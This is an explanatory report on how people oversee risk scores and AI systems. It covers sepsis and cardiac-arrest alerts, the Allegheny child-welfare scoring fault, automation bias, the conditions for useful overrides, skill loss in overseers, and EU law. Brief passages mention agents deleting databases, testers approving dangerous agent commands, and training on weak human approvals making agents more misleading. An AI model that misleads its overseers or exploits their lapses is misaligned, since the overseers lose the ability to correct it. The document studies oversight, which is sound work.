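*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) has the same weakness. Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of the patients with an alert within 24 hours, and about half as many of these patients had a cardiac arrest as those who were not reassessed or treated in that time. But the second group could include patients whose hearts stopped before staff could respond.

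Hospitals can also have a risk score trigger a response automatically, without waiting for someone to notice it. Nahass and colleagues evaluated an Epic deterioration score that triggers a call to the hospital's rapid response team. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that deaths fell and call-outs rose, though this too is only an association.

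### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports the largest randomised test here, with 60,055 patients in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. It used a simple score that gives one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and an altered mental state. Software calculated the score in every ward but at first hid the alerts. Every two months, it began showing them in five more wards, in random order.

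Staff who saw the alerts were more likely to test for signs of sepsis and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. In-hospital deaths within 90 days fell by a relative 15% (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). New kidney dialysis and emergency calls for patients who had collapsed both became more common, and it is unclear from the trial why.

Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticises the paper for stressing the relative reduction in deaths without discussing whether the absolute reduction matters in practice. If 4% of patients would otherwise die, for example, a 15% relative reduction prevents six deaths per 1,000 patients. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and more wards received alerts over time, so the analysis had to separate the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

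Smaller trials have mostly measured how quickly patients get treated. The 2026 review cited above describes a trial in an American emergency department, where a warning plus an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert cut the median wait from 50 minutes to 46. There was less time to save there because most patients already got antibiotics within an hour.

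None of the trials in this section compared a simple score with a sophisticated one. Still, the Saudi result suggests that a crude alert can help if it prompts staff to do something useful they would otherwise have delayed or skipped.

### Following a score too closely or not at all

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two opposite ways people can misuse a score. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. It causes errors of commission, such as treating a healthy patient because of a false alert, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a sick patient because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to stop using a tool after seeing it make mistakes, sometimes even when people know it is more accurate than they are.

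Staff may ignore alerts because most are false, rather than out of aversion to algorithms. A nurse who dismissed every alert from Epic's first sepsis model would have been correct 88% of the time. Dismissing every alert is still dangerous, because the patients in the other 12% of cases had sepsis.

Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle establish the truth, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Complicated tasks and time pressure make overreliance more likely. Supervising AI involves both kinds of judgement. An overseer may have to diagnose whether a command deletes a database and forecast whether a research plan will lead to an unsafe model. The same overseer might trust a score too much for the diagnosis and too little for the forecast.

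### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score in August 2016 to help screeners decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Two models use public records to estimate how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely someone is to call about the child again. The software converts these estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's score for placement outside the home is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

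A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zero, so the calculation missed parts of some families' histories and screeners saw the wrong scores. Most scores stayed close to the correct value, but some were far off. Nobody could ethically have run this as an experiment, so the fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how screeners responded to wrong scores. They recalculated the scores and compared them with screeners' decisions, leaving out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

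The screeners did use the score. They investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after its introduction, but among calls that the correct calculation put in the highest-risk group, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

However, staff did not always follow the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed and about 30% of the others. They also declined to investigate 34% of all calls that the software marked for mandatory investigation, and 43% of those it marked by mistake. The 34% includes the calls marked by mistake, so the rate for correctly marked calls must have been below 34%.

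Screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. They investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct ones, except among the highest scores. A fault that added false entries to families' histories might therefore have done more damage than one that removed real entries.

The recalculated score is a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove a screener was right. The investigations provide better evidence. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The social workers may have relied on the same family history as the screeners, but they had also visited the families.

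### What the screeners knew

Screeners heard the caller's account, which the score did not include. They could also open the county's records and see the correct history even when the software had calculated the score using zeros. They had time to look, and they had made these decisions without a score before August 2016, so they knew how to interpret the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of these factors probably helped, but a study of past decisions can't separate their effects.

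Screeners who read the records first and only glanced at the score would have produced much the same pattern without realising that a score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have discovered the fault if the software had displayed the inputs behind each score. But they might also have trusted that summary and stopped opening the records. People can evidently correct many individual decisions while the fault that produces the misleading scores remains.

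### When an override improves on the score

Overriding a score is useful only if people do it selectively. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 scores are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 60% of the wrong ones but also 5% of the right ones. The reviewer corrects 60 errors and creates 495 new ones. If w is the share of scores that are wrong, h the share of wrong scores that the reviewer overrides and g the share of right ones, overriding reduces the number of errors when

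w × h > (1 − w) × g

With these figures, the scores would have to be wrong at least 7.7% of the time for the reviewer to help. As a scorer improves, its overseer has to become more selective to add anything. This threshold changes if some errors do more harm than others, since preventing one disaster may justify many needless delays.

A supervisor who knows only that staff overrode 6% of scores therefore can't tell whether they caught mistakes or clicked at random. According to Gaube and colleagues, catching errors depends on whether a person can detect them, whether the overseer is able to do so, and whether the intervention works. The hospital and hotline studies suggest four conditions that are more concrete: independent information, time, authority and feedback on outcomes. Overseers of advanced AI have them to very different degrees.

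A doctor can examine the patient, and a developer can open the files an agent wants to delete and knows what the agent was supposed to do. The 1,053 testers who let most dangerous commands through in Anthropic's experiment had much less information. When the work is beyond the overseer's ability, nearly all the information comes from AI systems, in forms such as the agent's explanation or a monitor's score. If these miss the same problem, the overseer has nothing like the county's records to check them against. The closest substitute is evidence that doesn't depend on an AI system's judgement, such as a trial run or a computer-checked proof, but it is available only for some kinds of work.

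People supervising an AI agent have less time for each decision than hotline staff do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's messages an hour. Approving each reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but a researcher who checked only overall patterns might not notice a harm until it had built up. Baum and colleagues propose that the researcher decide in advance what the agent may do, which values it should respect and when it must ask, then inspect the results and revise the rules.

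This moves human effort to moments when people have time to think, but the inspection works only if the researcher can recognise a bad result. A manager who delegates to an employee can ask whether they understand why a rule matters. Baum and colleagues point out that having such a conversation with an AI agent may not change how it behaves.

Authority is probably the easiest condition to provide, because a company can give reviewers the power to stop an agent. Allegheny's screeners overrode about a third of the mandatory flags, even though each override required a supervisor's agreement. That power is less useful when reviewers receive the record after the event, as they did with OpenAI's March monitor. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

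Feedback is the hardest to supply. Doctors usually learn within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a child-welfare agency learns much less about the calls it doesn't investigate. A developer finds out quickly that an agent has deleted a database, but might never discover a subtle flaw in AI-written safety research.

Feedback on an easily measured proxy can improve the proxy without improving the outcome. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which a language model checked patients' records and told physicians whether their care had met the official sepsis standard. Compliance with the standard rose, but 30-day mortality was no different.

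### Whether overseers lose the skill they need

Allegheny's screeners had learned their job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect the problem to grow and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's (1983) argument that automation takes over the routine work through which operators maintain their skills, but leaves them the rare, difficult cases that require those skills most.

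Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. A tired reviewer approves plans that are confident and easy to skim. Training on these approvals could make agents more misleading, as in Wen's experiment, though here the evaluators would also be getting worse.

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after hospitals introduced AI assistance, their experienced doctors detected such growths in 22.4% of procedures done without the AI, down from 28.4% before its introduction.

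*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this a contested first signal. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could explain the drop, and an earlier randomised trial had found that this kind of AI did not improve detection. Older evidence from aviation shows that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, which are closer to what an overseer does.

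None of this evidence directly tests the claim about oversight. The colonoscopy doctors used AI to help with their own work rather than supervising a system that did it for them. The randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin are stronger evidence of cause and effect, but they concern developers who failed to acquire a skill, not experts who lost one. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on developers' own reports and on early measurements of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Their warning is plausible, but how fast experienced overseers lose their skills is still unknown.

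One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the person has to keep in mind. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust and do nothing about long shifts. A third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and that training on human preferences depends on the same weakened judges.

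Their remedies aim to keep people practised and alert:

- Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- They take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks.
- The organisation plants known errors and gives reviewers who miss them a rest or retraining.
- The people who approve an agent's work are not the ones who benefit from its approval.

Planted errors would also provide some of the missing feedback. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Users may also resist, since early evidence suggests they dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Hospitals and software companies would have to pay for slower work now to preserve a skill whose loss they might not notice for years.

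### Scores and overseers in European law

EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and are based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it made no such decisions, because it only supplied scores and the banks decided whether to lend. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lending decision may therefore count as automated even when a bank employee makes it, if the employee almost always follows the score.

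Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this for each decision. Baum and colleagues think setting rules for an agent in advance would arguably satisfy the article too.

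A system that scores people's creditworthiness would count as high-risk, but a coding agent normally would not. Under the Act's original text, Article 14 applies to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
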